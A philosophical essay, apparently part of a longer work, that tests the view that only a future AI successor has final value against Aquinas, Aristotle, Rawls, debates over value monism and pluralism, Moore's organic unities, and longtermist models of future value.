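The most persuasive argument is that a last end is a person's complete good, which leaves nothing further to want. If the woman could see her brother as often as she liked but still longed to read Homer, then her brother's company wasn't her complete good. So she can't have two separate complete goods. This is true by the definition of "complete", but it doesn't settle whether the complete good is one thing or a collection. Aquinas accepts that it can be a collection when he discusses philosophers who named pleasure, tranquillity, the basic goods of nature, and virtue as four last ends. He replies that they took the four as parts of a single good. By the same reasoning, the woman's last end could be a single good made up of reading Homer, seeing her brother and having healthy teeth.

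Aquinas also argues that willing must start from something we want by nature, just as reasoning starts from things we know by nature, and that nature tends toward only one thing. An atheist has little reason to accept that last premise, since evolution seems to have given us natural desires for food, sex, company and many other things. Aquinas thinks that nature has aims because God directs it, as an archer directs an arrow, so within his system the premise rests on theology. But even if God directs nature, he could direct it toward more than one end.

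Aquinas's remaining reason is that acts get their kind from their ends, everything we can will belongs to a single genus, and each genus has one first principle. The last end is this principle, so there is only one. But things can belong to one genus without depending on one member of it. Green, following David Oderberg, compares "the good" in Aristotle's opening sentence to colour. Red and blue are both colours, but no further coloured thing makes them so. Similarly, everything we want may be good in some respect without there being one good thing that we want in all of it. Aquinas also supports the argument by claiming that the whole human race has by nature one last end, but this is at least as controversial as the conclusion.

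Aquinas next claims that we want everything for the sake of the last end. He says that whatever we want, we want as good, either as our complete good or as tending toward it. The obvious objection is that people play games and study the stars for no further purpose. He answers that play and study are goods of the person who enjoys them, and that the complete good includes a person's study. He adds that we needn't always have the last end in mind, just as a traveller doesn't think about his destination at every step. This is a sensible answer, but it makes "for the sake of" much weaker. A game can be for the sake of a complete good by being a small part of it, and then the game has value of its own.

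Aquinas says that everyone wants a complete good, but some people look for it in riches and others in pleasure. He identifies the true last end as what a person with well-ordered desires would want, which is God, whom human beings attain by knowing and loving him. Without this theology, there may be no single thing that could satisfy every desire, or that is the end of all people and not just of one person.

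A person who put a successor in God's place would have to show that the successor could fill the same role. They would also have to view the past very differently. For Aquinas, God already exists, and other things are good because goodness flows from God into them. A successor doesn't exist yet, and on the sole-source view it shares none of its goodness with us.

### Dominant and inclusive ends

Aquinas's four-part good is an example of what Hardie calls an inclusive end. Someone with an inclusive end recognizes that some of the things she wants matter more to her than others and that some conflict, and she tries to fit the most important ones into a single plan. A dominant end is one object that she wants above everything else, such as fame or scientific knowledge. Hardie mentions Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel, but he thinks very few people live like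 this. Most people plan their lives to some extent without a dominant end.

Hardie thinks that Aristotle confused the two. In places Aristotle seems to describe an inclusive end, for instance when he says that the end of politics must include the ends of the other sciences. But his official view at the end of the work is that philosophical contemplation is the supreme end. Hardie considers this a mistake, because the best life can't consist in getting one thing we want and losing all the rest, which would be "too high a price to pay even for philosophy". He also points out that devotion to one activity may require us to interrupt it. A city may have to order an astronomer to leave his observatory if nobody could study astronomy otherwise.

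Ackrill argues that Aristotle consistently meant an inclusive end. Aristotle's word for happiness, *eudaimonia*, refers to a whole life going well. Ackrill says we can without contradiction want pleasure both for itself and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, if *eudaimonia* consists of activities that are ends in themselves. Vranas borrows an example from C. D. C. Reeve, of someone who plays the cello both for its own sake and to contribute to a string quartet. The cello part is part of the quartet's music rather than a tool for producing it. On this reading, *eudaimonia* is the most final end because it includes all the other final ends, so nothing is left for it to be a means to.

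This also explains a puzzling passage in which Aristotle says that happiness is the most desirable thing "without being counted as one good thing among others". If we did count it that way, he says, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable. Nothing can be added to a life that already includes every good. But if happiness were just one good activity, such as contemplation, it could be improved, because contemplation with a good dinner is better than contemplation without one.

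If a successor were the point of history, it would be a dominant end, a single thing that comes after everything else. The good era in History A isn't part of the successor in the way that the cello part belongs to the quartet. It therefore seems that the successor fails Aristotle's test too, because History A seems better than History B although both end with the same successor. A defender of the sole-source view can consistently reply that the happy years in A add nothing because they aren't good, but this reply assumes the exclusivity claim instead of supporting it.

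The inclusive reading of Aristotle remains controversial. Baker (2019), in *What is 'the best and most perfect virtue'?*, describes a rival camp of "monists", who tend to think that Aristotle places theoretical wisdom at the centre of the human good. (This is a view about which activity makes a human life go best, not value monism.) Scholars have often thought that Aristotle's argument from the function of human beings can't support such a narrow conclusion, but Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, argues that it can. Even if the monists are right, Aristotle still says that we choose honour and pleasure for themselves, and people in Athens were already engaged in contemplation.

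### Rawls's criticism

Rawls gives the best-known criticism of dominant ends in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). He begins by explaining why they are attractive. Suppose you want to see the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, but you have time for only one city. You can try to describe your wishes more precisely, hoping that one trip will satisfy them all, but you may still have to choose. If you had a dominant end, you would never face this problem, because every choice would be about the means to that end, and only ignorance or miscalculation could stop you from finding the answer.

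Rawls's main example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that our end is to serve God and thereby save our souls. As Rawls reports it, Loyola thinks we should prefer health to sickness, and a long life to a short one, only insofar as this serves God. Otherwise we should be indifferent, like a balanced pair of scales. A person who lives this way may still enjoy friends and games, because rest makes people better at serious work, but only as long as they don't interfere with serving God.

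If only the successor had final value, we would have to think about friendship in almost the same way. So we can't refute the sole-source view by pointing out that people need friends and holidays. Its defender will agree that they do, because engineers make mistakes when they are exhausted.

Rawls argues that such ends seem reasonable only while they are vague. If God is a moral being and we don't know exactly what he wants, we must still weigh the same competing considerations to serve him. Once the end is something definite, such as political power or material wealth, the fanaticism becomes obvious. The same could be true when the end is a successor. If "a worthy successor" means whichever successor would be best, we still have to decide how much its happiness, knowledge and kindness each matter. Defining it as the machine with the greatest computing power would make the end definite,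 but few people would sacrifice everything else to it.

Rawls argues that hedonism does not avoid the dilemma, even though pleasure is fairly definite and people find it in roses, chocolate and love. He thinks that preferring one quality of feeling above everything else is just as unbalanced as preferring wealth above everything else. A hedonist also still has to choose between ends, since pleasures vary in kind as well as in length and intensity. Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, and we cannot work out from the idea of pleasure whether he was right.

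But Rawls admits that subordinating everything to one end doesn't strictly violate his principles of rational choice, such as taking effective means to our aims and preferring a plan that achieves everything another plan does and something more. He says that subordinating everything in this way nevertheless "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad".

So his criticism leaves the sole-source view consistent, and a defender can accept the charge of madness just as they accept ranking History B above History C. The two objections both rely on our confidence that friendship and happiness matter apart from any further aim, so they aren't independent evidence. But Rawls adds that treating wealth, power or pleasure as the only end seems wrong in the same way, so a defender must explain why a successor is different. It isn't enough to say that a successor is more important. A doctor who gives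 her whole life to ending malaria has an important aim and doesn't seem mad, but she would if she thought the children she saved were worth nothing.

Another part of the criticism has less force against the sole-source view. Rawls says that human good is varied because our aims are varied, and he thinks of a person's good as the success of a rational plan of life. But the sole-source view concerns what has value regardless of anyone's plans. Its defenders can agree that people want many things but deny that getting them is good for its own sake. They need a different theory of value from Rawls's, but he can't refute that theory just by describing what people want.

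Rawls does remove one reason for believing in a single end. If we couldn't choose rationally without one, we would have to look for it, however strange the candidates were. Rawls thinks we can choose without one by reflecting carefully on our options and then deciding which plan we most prefer, within the limits of justice. Sometimes no rule will settle the choice, but that is also true of many choices sensible people make every day.

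His objection is also stronger against some views about a successor than others. He says that a dominant end must be "at least lexically prior" to our other aims, which allows those aims to have some value of their own. Suppose two ways of creating the same successor are equally reliable, but one involves a famine. Someone who gives the successor lexical priority will choose the way without the famine, while a defender of the sole-source view has no reason to prefer either.

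## One kind of value or several

Even if people can choose sensibly without a dominant end, it might still be true that only one thing is good for its own sake. So we need to ask whether the things that might have final value in the long-term future are all good for the same reason.

### Five candidates

We can test each candidate by imagining a future that contains every good thing except that one. If the future seems worse without it, and we haven't accidentally changed anything else, that is some evidence that the candidate has final value.

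The most familiar candidate is well-being, or how well lives go for those who live them. Suppose a successor civilisation maps every galaxy, composes symphonies and keeps the old cities of Earth in perfect repair, but nobody in it feels or wants anything. Nothing that happens there is good or bad for anyone. The reader has to judge whether this future is better than empty space.

Knowledge and skill may also be valuable in themselves. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends perfectionism, the view that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as the capacities to understand the world and to carry out difficult plans. Imagine a future lacking only these goods, in which people spend a billion years in good health and good company but never learn anything or become good at anything. Is their future missing something valuable, even though they are perfectly content?

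Beauty is more controversial. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, wrote that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, replied that he did think it rational. In the chapter *Hedonism* he describes two worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, and the other is "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful one to exist.

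Suppose a happy and learned civilisation never leaves its own solar system, and all the planets it will never see are heaps of filth. This future lacks only beauty that nobody sees, and the reader has to judge whether it would be better if those planets looked like the Alps. This is hard to judge fairly because we can't picture the unseen Alps without, in a sense, looking at them. Moore himself came to give the case very little weight, writing in a later chapter, *The Ideal*, that the value of beauty nobody sees is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

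Johann Frick argues that humanity itself has final value, which gives us a reason to make sure it continues. This needn't be a reason to create as many people as possible, just as someone who values tigers needn't want as many tigers as possible. To isolate this good, suppose the last humans die peacefully of old age and artificial beings take over. These beings are as happy as we would have been, their science is just as good, and they look after everything we built. The question is whether the end of humanity is still a loss.

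G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism about valuable things, according to which we have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if we could replace it with something a little more valuable. Humanity might flourish for another million years, but soon demolish every old building, abandon every present language and cut down every ancient wood, each time putting something slightly better in its place. This case raises the question of whether anything has gone wrong if every exchange is an improvement.

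Cohen's view makes sense only if some existing things already have value, and Frick's implies that humanity does. So anyone who accepts either view must reject the claim that nothing before the achievement has value.

Someone who finds a loss in several of these futures has a reason to be a pluralist. The reason isn't conclusive, because a monist may be able to explain all the losses in terms of one good, and monists have general arguments for trying.

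### The case for one kind of value

Monism is simpler. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, monists can complain that a bare list of values lacks depth, since it doesn't show what makes its items values. A pluralist may be unable to say why knowledge and beauty are on the list but owning a lot of gravel isn't. A hedonist can answer that knowledge and beauty give people pleasure and that owning gravel mostly doesn't.

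Patricia Marino replies that an explanation isn't better just because it has fewer principles. If there really are several values, the true explanation is the one that mentions them all. A monist could object that this assumes what is in dispute, because simplicity is supposed to help us find out how many values there are. But simplicity favours monism only if the two theories fit our judgments about equally well, and pluralists deny that they do. The monist's explanation also stops somewhere, since a hedonist has no further answer to why pleasure is good. Hedonism is also not quite as simple as it looks. Shelly Kagan points out that we need an account of what makes lives go badly as well as what makes them go well. A lack of pleasure can't be all that makes them go badly, because a migraine is worse than that.

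Monists also argue that we couldn't choose between options without a common measure. Suppose engineers could build a successor that understands more or one that enjoys more. If understanding matters only because of the enjoyment it brings, the engineers know what to calculate, though the calculation is difficult. If understanding and enjoyment are separate values, there may seem to be nothing to calculate.

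Bernard Williams called the assumption behind this argument "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". He pointed out that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating both as examples of some third thing. A town council does this when it pays extra for a stone bridge, and it would be odd to deny that it has made a comparison. Ruth Chang explains the argument's mistake by distinguishing incommensurable values, which can't be measured in a common unit, from incomparable values, about which no comparison is true at all. Two values can lack a common unit and still be comparable.

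This answers the claim that comparison is impossible, but it doesn't explain how we compare values. Some pluralists appeal to practical wisdom, an ability to see what is best in a particular case, but this explains little unless they say how that ability works. Chang gives a more detailed account. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and a candidate who has no original ideas but knows slightly more history. The first is clearly the more talented philosopher. Chang calls philosophical talent a "covering value" here, a more comprehensive value that includes originality and historical knowledge. She thinks that covering values, most of which have no name, let us compare other values in the same way.

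An obvious objection is that a covering value is just the monist's single value under another name. A pluralist can answer that a covering value depends on the several values that make it up, and they don't depend on it. For example, someone is a talented philosopher partly because she is original, but her talent isn't what makes her original. Similarly, one future can be better overall because its inhabitants are happy and understand a great deal, but being better overall isn't what makes their happiness good.

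We can call this combination moderate pluralism. It holds that there are several basic values and that we compare them by a less basic standard. This seems coherent to me, but pluralists still have a lot to work out, because we have a fairly settled idea of what makes a talented philosopher but no comparable idea of what makes a good billion years.

Hedonists argue more specifically that other goods matter only through experience. A painting seems to lose its value if nobody could ever enjoy it, and hedonists infer that its value lay in the enjoyment. Sidgwick thought that, once we see the alternatives clearly, we will agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only insofar as they lead to happiness or to the perfection of human existence. In the same passage he refused to count the existence of God or other superhuman intelligences as a practical end, saying that nobody could yet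 discuss scientifically how our actions affect them. People who can build a superhuman successor are in a different position, because their actions affect whether it exists.

Hedonists infer too much from the claim that a painting is worthless without anyone to enjoy it. The claim implies that enjoyment is necessary for the painting's value, but enjoyment may not be the whole of that value. Hedonism also faces a well-known kind of counterexample, which goes back to Robert Nozick's experience machine. In one version, two women's lives feel exactly the same from the inside. One has loyal friends and makes real discoveries in physics. The other only believes she does, because someone is deceiving her very skilfully. Most people would rather their daughter had the first life, although hedonism implies that the two are equally good.

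A hedonist can reply that we shouldn't trust our reaction. In real life, people who are deceived usually find out, and it hurts, so we have learned to dislike deception even in a story where nobody finds out. This is possible, but people keep the reaction after considering the story carefully, and the hedonist needs evidence that habit explains it. Until then, the case counts against the claim that only experience matters, though not against monism in general. A monist could still think that the only good is getting what we want, and the deceived woman doesn't get what she wants.

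### Variety and regret

Pluralists begin with the variety of good things. A joke at a funeral, the patience of a good nurse and an understanding of why the sky is blue all seem worth having, but it is hard to believe they are worth having for the same reason.

We also respond to good things in different ways, by loving some of them, protecting others and using others up. Elizabeth Anderson points out that parents don't direct their love at an "aggregate child collective", in which a gain to one child could make up for the sacrifice of another. Frick's and Cohen's views fit this observation, since both concern valuable things that we should preserve and not just produce more of. Monists can say that one value explains why all these things matter, even though we should treat them differently. But then they have to explain why we should protect that value in some cases and increase it in others.

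One monist explanation of the variety is that things are valuable because people want them, and people want hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge for different features. Those features can vary even if there is only one value. But people also want things that are bad for them, or that they wouldn't want if they knew more. If the theory counts only informed or sensible desires, it needs a standard for picking them out, and that standard may reintroduce other values.

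Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue for pluralism by appealing to regret. Suppose a town rightly floods a valley to make a reservoir it badly needs, and people who supported the decision are still sorry about the valley. If there were only one kind of value, the town would have exchanged less of it for more, like someone who takes ten pounds instead of five, and nobody sensible regrets that. In Stocker's words, the better option "lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser". But if the valley and the water are valuable in different ways, the water doesn't replace what the town has lost.

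Hurka replies on the monist's behalf. If you can give five units of pleasure to Ann or ten to Bob, you are right to choose Bob, but you can still regret that Ann gets nothing. The example involves only one kind of value, but it would have gone to different people. The monist can treat the reservoir similarly. Perhaps the valley contributed to the single value through beauty and the reservoir contributes to it through health, and it is reasonable to regret the loss of the beauty.

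The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a limit to this reply. You may be sad for Ann because you care about her, but the monist's theory counts only pleasure as a moral value, not "pleasure for Ann" separately. You have produced as much pleasure as you could. So Hurka explains why you feel regret, but perhaps not why you should think something of moral importance is missing. A monist can add that people get attached to what they give up, but this doesn't explain why a visitor with no connection to the valley might also think its loss matters.

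I think the argument from regret supports pluralism only weakly. Parents who can take only one of their twins to the circus will be sorry for the one who stays at home, although the two outings would have been good in the same way. Such regret may be partly about the child who misses out, and not about a further kind of value.

Both explanations of regret contradict the sole-source view, so it hardly matters to that view which is correct. Pluralists say that we can lose something of a different kind, and Hurka says that we can lose something that would have been good in a different place. On the sole-source view, neither loss is possible unless it affects the achievement. The view implies that if people ruined a thousand happy years to make the successor slightly more likely, their descendants would have nothing to regret.

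Monists can accommodate more of these judgments if they allow the single value to differ in quality as well as in amount. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others, so the pleasure of understanding a proof may count for more than an equal amount of pleasure from ice cream. On this view, which we can call moderate monism, someone who chooses the proof also has something to regret, because they miss a kind of pleasure that the proof doesn't provide.

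Moore thought that Mill had given up hedonism without noticing. If one pleasure is better than another without being greater, something other than pleasure seems to make it better. A moderate monist can reply that a variety of pleasure is like a square, which has equal sides but is still a rectangle. The pleasure of ice cream has a particular feel, but it is good because it is a pleasure. This keeps pleasure more basic than its varieties, as monism requires. But the monist still has to explain why the feel of one pleasure should count for more than that of another, and how much ice cream, if any, would make up for the loss of the proof.

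The two moderate positions are now quite close, since both allow for many different goods, for comparisons between them and for regret. They disagree about which explains the other, the single standard or the several goods. Either position makes a future full of different good things easy to understand.

### Wholes and their parts

According to Moore's principle of organic unities, the value of a whole can be more or less than the sum of the values of its parts, and need not even be proportional to that sum.

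Moore's example in *The Ideal* is hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Someone could have the right emotion without being aware of any notes, and this would be worth little. Someone could also hear every note without grasping the melody or harmony, or grasp them and feel nothing. To use invented numbers, the emotion alone might be worth 1 and the awareness alone 1, while hearing the symphony with both is worth 20. Moore thinks the combination may even be bad if the same emotion is about something ugly.

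The principle blocks a common argument for monism. Even if every valuable experience contains some pleasure, and its other parts are worthless without the pleasure, it does not follow that all the value is in the pleasure. Pleasure alone may be worth much less than the experience it belongs to, and then the other parts make a difference even though they have no value by themselves. Moore therefore tests for value by imagining things in complete isolation. He thinks that a given amount of pleasure, if nothing else existed, would be worth far less than most of the enjoyments that contain it.

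Moore complains that philosophers who describe an ideal world have usually looked for the best single thing, although two great goods together are often much better than either alone, even if one is clearly inferior to the other. This counts against a future built from a single good. For example, a successor that spent a billion years in contemplation might be worse than one that contemplated a little less and also had friendships.

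However, the principle doesn't always favour adding more, because adding something good can make a whole worse. Moore even accepts that the best possible whole might contain none of the goods we know. An advocate of a successor could use this to defend Faggella's hope for kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine. If Moore is right, nobody can prove that they don't exist. But Moore also says that we can't judge how valuable something is unless we have it before our minds. So we aren't entitled to claim that an unimaginable future would be better than the ones we can imagine, and certainly not that it would make all the known goods worthless.

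Philosophers also disagree about whether organic unities support pluralism. Chang thinks that adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else may fail to improve it, because the life is then unbalanced. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz respond that balance is one of the respects in which a life can be good or bad. They think a whole can get worse only by getting worse in some respect, so we should add that respect to the list of those that matter rather than suppose that good parts have made a bad whole. Moore does not need to add one, because he thinks a whole can have more or less goodness than its parts combined.

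A defender of the sole-source view can use Moore's principle to argue that the achievement itself, the successor, may be valuable as a whole even though none of its components would be worth anything alone. This is consistent, but it doesn't show that other wholes lack value. A person who listened to the Fifth Symphony in 1810 had the emotion and the awareness together, so on Moore's account that experience was very good.

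### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky once wanted to build a superintelligence to discover what matters. He later argued that most superintelligences would create almost nothing of value. *Value is Fragile* describes minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one.

A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel as if it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it hadn't. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because it placed no value on conscious experience, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible. He thinks each of these futures would be dull or pointless, and that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be".

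*Complexity of value* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Human values are complex if no short set of rules can summarise them, and fragile if losing even a small part of them would lead to results that most of us would find unacceptable. A phone number is fragile in a similar way, because if you get one of its ten digits wrong, you don't reach your friend. Values could be complex without being fragile, just as a complicated recipe may still taste fine without the parsley.

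Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. What we value has several components.
2. For some of these components, a future that has all the others but lacks this one is worth almost nothing.
3. A sufficiently powerful mind will shape the future according to its own values.
4. A mind whose values don't come from ours in detail will very probably lack one of the crucial components.
5. So a future shaped by such a mind will very probably be worth almost nothing.

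The fourth step is about how minds work. Yudkowsky thinks that our dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution, and that most minds would explore for a while and then settle on the best thing they had found. His usual example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He says he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doubts it will come about unless somebody who wants it makes it happen.

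The second step, which is about value, is stronger in some cases than in others. A future in which nobody feels anything, like that of the successor with no well-being, plausibly has no value. The case of boredom is much less clear. A hedonist will say that if the thousandth replay is as pleasant as the first, it is as good as the first. Repetition usually gives humans less pleasure, but Yudkowsky's mind never tires of anything. Even a pluralist might call the endless replay a terrible waste without calling it worthless, since a wonderful evening doesn't lose all its value when somebody has it again. The phone number analogy makes it hard to distinguish the claim that a future is far less good than it could have been from the stronger claim that it is almost worthless.

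In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of human qualities to preserve. He says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. This implies that each of the three is necessary, not that any of them is the only good, even though losing one can ruin everything else. A future with consciousness but neither sympathy nor boredom would be ruined too. Yudkowsky is warning against designing a future around one value, because whoever chooses that value is likely to leave out something else that matters.

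### Doubts about a single scale

Moderate monists and moderate pluralists both assume that we can at least rank possible futures from better to worse. Larry Temkin doubts this because he thinks "better than" is not always transitive, though most people assume it is. On his view, X can be better than Y, and Y better than Z, without X being better than Z.

Suppose you are going to live for an extremely long time. Two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of torture that is very slightly milder. Those four years seem better than eight years of a pain slightly milder still. We can keep doubling the length and reducing the pain a little each time until it is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, the two years of torture are better than the very long period of extra mosquito bites, but nearly everyone would choose the bites.

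Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Length matters most when two pains are almost equally intense, but intensity matters most when one is torture and the other is an itch. So an option's value may depend on what we compare it with, in which case no single number can represent it. We can construct a similar series of long-term futures, in which each has twice as many people as the one before, with lives that are only slightly less good. Each step may look like an improvement, but the last future has an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and many people think it is worse than the first.

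One reply is that we are very bad at imagining long periods and large numbers, so we should distrust our reaction to a trillion years of mosquito bites. Another is that people with circular preferences can be exploited. If you prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, someone could charge you a penny for each exchange and return you to where you started. Temkin's defenders answer that you can follow a rule against such trades whatever you think about value. That answers the objection about exploitation but not the first reply. It seems more likely that we have misjudged one of the steps than that "better than" isn't transitive, although philosophers have had great difficulty agreeing on which step.

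Chang's challenge is less drastic. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. For example, one future might have magnificent music and another magnificent science, with neither seeming better. If they were exactly equal, adding one pleasant afternoon to the musical future would make it better than the scientific one, but it doesn't seem to. Chang thinks we can rationally commit ourselves to one of two options that are on a par, although our reasons don't require us to. Critics suggest that we are just ignorant, or that "better" is vague, like "bald", and that one future may be better even if we can't tell which.

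Both challenges apply to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future. Suppose one policy will certainly save 10 million people and another has a one in a million chance of making 100 trillion good lives possible. The expected number of lives is 10 million for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so someone who puts all value on one scale and maximises the expected total will choose the second. If the policies are on a par, or if no single scale can represent the value of such different outcomes, it isn't irrational to save the 10 million.

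This is a reasonable warning against mechanical calculation, but it applies less widely than it may seem to. Chang's cases are most convincing when they compare different kinds of good, like music and science, while both policies here aim at people having good lives. We may also object to gambling on one chance in a million without thinking that lives are hard to compare. Temkin's examples are more relevant to the choice if the 100 trillion lives would be much less good than the 10 million, since we would then have to weigh the quality of lives against their number.

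The sole-source view avoids these puzzles only by giving every pain and every ordinary life a value of zero. A history is then worth something if it contains the achievement and nothing if it doesn't, so histories are easy to rank and the ranking never goes round in a circle. The puzzles return once there is more than one possible successor, because we would have to compare a brilliant one that lasts for a thousand years with a slightly duller one that lasts for two thousand, and so on down the series.

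### From one kind of value to one valuable thing

Suppose that monism is true after all, and let G be the single feature that makes things good. A defender of the sole-source view could argue as follows:

1. Only things that have G are good for their own sake.
2. Only the achievement has G.
3. So only the achievement is good for its own sake.

The argument is valid, but monism provides only the first premise. The second is false for every familiar candidate for G, since the world already contains pleasure, knowledge, excellence, beauty and satisfied desires. It wouldn't help to identify G with being part of humanity, as someone impressed by Frick might, or with already being valuable, which Cohen's conservatism takes for granted.

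The defender might propose a G that only the achievement has, such as pleasure greater than any human being can feel, or complete knowledge. Either would make the second premise true if the successor is as remarkable as its advocates hope. But most goods come in degrees, and we would need a reason to think that slightly less than the required amount is worth nothing. The argument from simplicity now counts against the defender, because "pleasure is good" is a simpler theory than "pleasure is good above a certain level and worthless below it".

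The other reasons for being a monist don't support the sole-source view either. Monists want to explain what friendship, music and a good meal have in common, but on the sole-source view there is nothing to explain, since none of them is good for its own sake. Monists also want a common measure for comparing different good things, which we don't need if only one thing is good. The hedonist's observation that goods matter through experience applies to anyone who has experiences.

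Monism also allows for bad things before the successor. Even if nothing earlier had G, there could be plenty of its opposite, as pain is the opposite of pleasure. History D would then be worse than nothing.

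## Necessary, far larger or higher ranked, but not the only source

People who can't show that a successor would be the only good thing in history can make the weaker claim that it is necessary, that it outweighs everything else, or that it has lexical priority. These claims often lead to the same decisions as the sole-source view, but they all allow a happy life today to be good for its own sake.

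### A product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how much of the best achievable value humanity is likely to get if it survives. They give a value of 0 to extinction without a morally valuable successor, and a value of 1 to the best future we could realistically hope for. They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

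V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N, where each factor lies between 0 and 1.

With three factors at 0.9, V = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If one factor drops to 0.1, V falls to 0.081, even though the factors still average 0.63. If any factor is 0, V is 0 too. For this reason, a world of happy, free and identical clones might be worth very little.

On this model, very good futures are rare. Suppose each of five factors is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of V is 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the life of someone who has good friends, enough money and excellent health apart from chronic pain. One problem can take away much of the value of the other advantages.

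Every factor in this model is necessary for value, but none is the only source of it. If three factors start at 0.9 and we halve one of them, V falls from 0.729 to about 0.36. On the sole-source view, V would depend only on the successor, so everything else could fall to 0 without lowering V.

To apply the model to Histories A to D, let h be how well the human era goes and s how good the successor is, with s = 0 if there isn't one, and suppose that V = h × s. If h is 0.9 in the good era and 0.1 in the miserable one, and the successor scores 0.9, then A is worth 0.81 and B is worth 0.09. C and D have no successor, so both are worth 0. The model therefore ranks A far above B, as most people would, but it makes C no more valuable than D, even though humanity is happy in C and wretched in D.

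Someone who thinks a successor is necessary doesn't have to accept this result about C and D, because a successor can be necessary in a weaker sense. Suppose a history goes well overall only if it scores more than 0.5, the level at which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great", and V = 0.4h + 0.6s. A history without a successor can then score at most 0.4. But C now scores 0.36 and D only 0.04, so the happiness in C adds value even though C doesn't go well overall.

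Something can also be necessary without having final value. People need oxygen to be happy, but oxygen isn't good for its own sake. Similarly, if only a network of machines could protect life from some distant disaster, a good long-term future would need the machines even if they felt nothing and were valuable only as a means. The reverse inference does hold, because if the successor were the only thing with final value, no history could have any value without it.

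A more serious problem is that the product model leaves out negative value. Numbers between 0 and 1 never have a negative product, so in this model even the worst possible future is no worse than extinction. But humanity might spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or create billions of conscious machines and treat them cruelly. A future that contained little else would surely be worse than an empty universe. The model can be fixed by keeping the product for good things and subtracting a separate total, b, for bad things. With three factors at 0.9 and b = 1, V = 0.9³ − 1 = −0.271, so History D can be worse than nothing. Letting the factors go below 0 would be a worse fix, because two terrible features could then make a future good, since −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25.

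*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the series to which the essay belongs, is mainly about making good futures better rather than avoiding futures that are bad overall. MacAskill does take the risk of vast suffering seriously, and estimates that, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. The series' focus on good futures is reasonable, but it means that the product model can't help us assess the nothing-before claim, which denies that even the worst suffering in human history has been bad.

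### Adding up value over time

Ord's curve of humanity's value over time does allow for bad periods, because the curve can go below zero. Let v(t) be the value of humanity at time t, with the present at t = 0, and let τ be the time when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ,

where v̄ is the average value over the whole period. To compare the future with the present century, Ord multiplies two ratios: how much better the average future century is than ours, and how many centuries there are. A typical species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If we last that much longer, and the average century is ten times as good as this one, the future is worth 100,000 times as much as the present century. He thinks that each ratio could be a billion or more.

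The present century is then a very thin strip under the curve, but it is still part of the area. If everyone alive today became miserable, the total would be smaller, though only by a tiny proportion.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives might be at stake. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10¹⁰ human beings. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling these stars prevents more than 10¹³ possible lives. If computers could support minds like ours, every second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹.

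Bostrom thinks that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about developing technology as fast as we can, though these numbers may seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might bring settlement forward by years or decades, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. A one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that it never happens would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million.

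This reasoning doesn't make present lives worthless. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of us will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, he says, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps forty years of life from each of the six billion or so people alive when he wrote, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Those years are worth just as much when we also count possible future people, but the total value of the future lives is much larger.

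In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make a similar comparison for people deciding how to spend money. Applied to value, strong longtermism holds that, in the most important decisions we face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after the next hundred years or so.

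In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets as an example of doing good in the near future. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully chosen work on the safety of advanced AI would reduce the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction by 0.001 percentage points. On their most cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 of this work does as much good as saving 100 lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings, it does as much good as saving a trillion. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the effects of AI safety work, so the conclusion depends heavily on their judgment.

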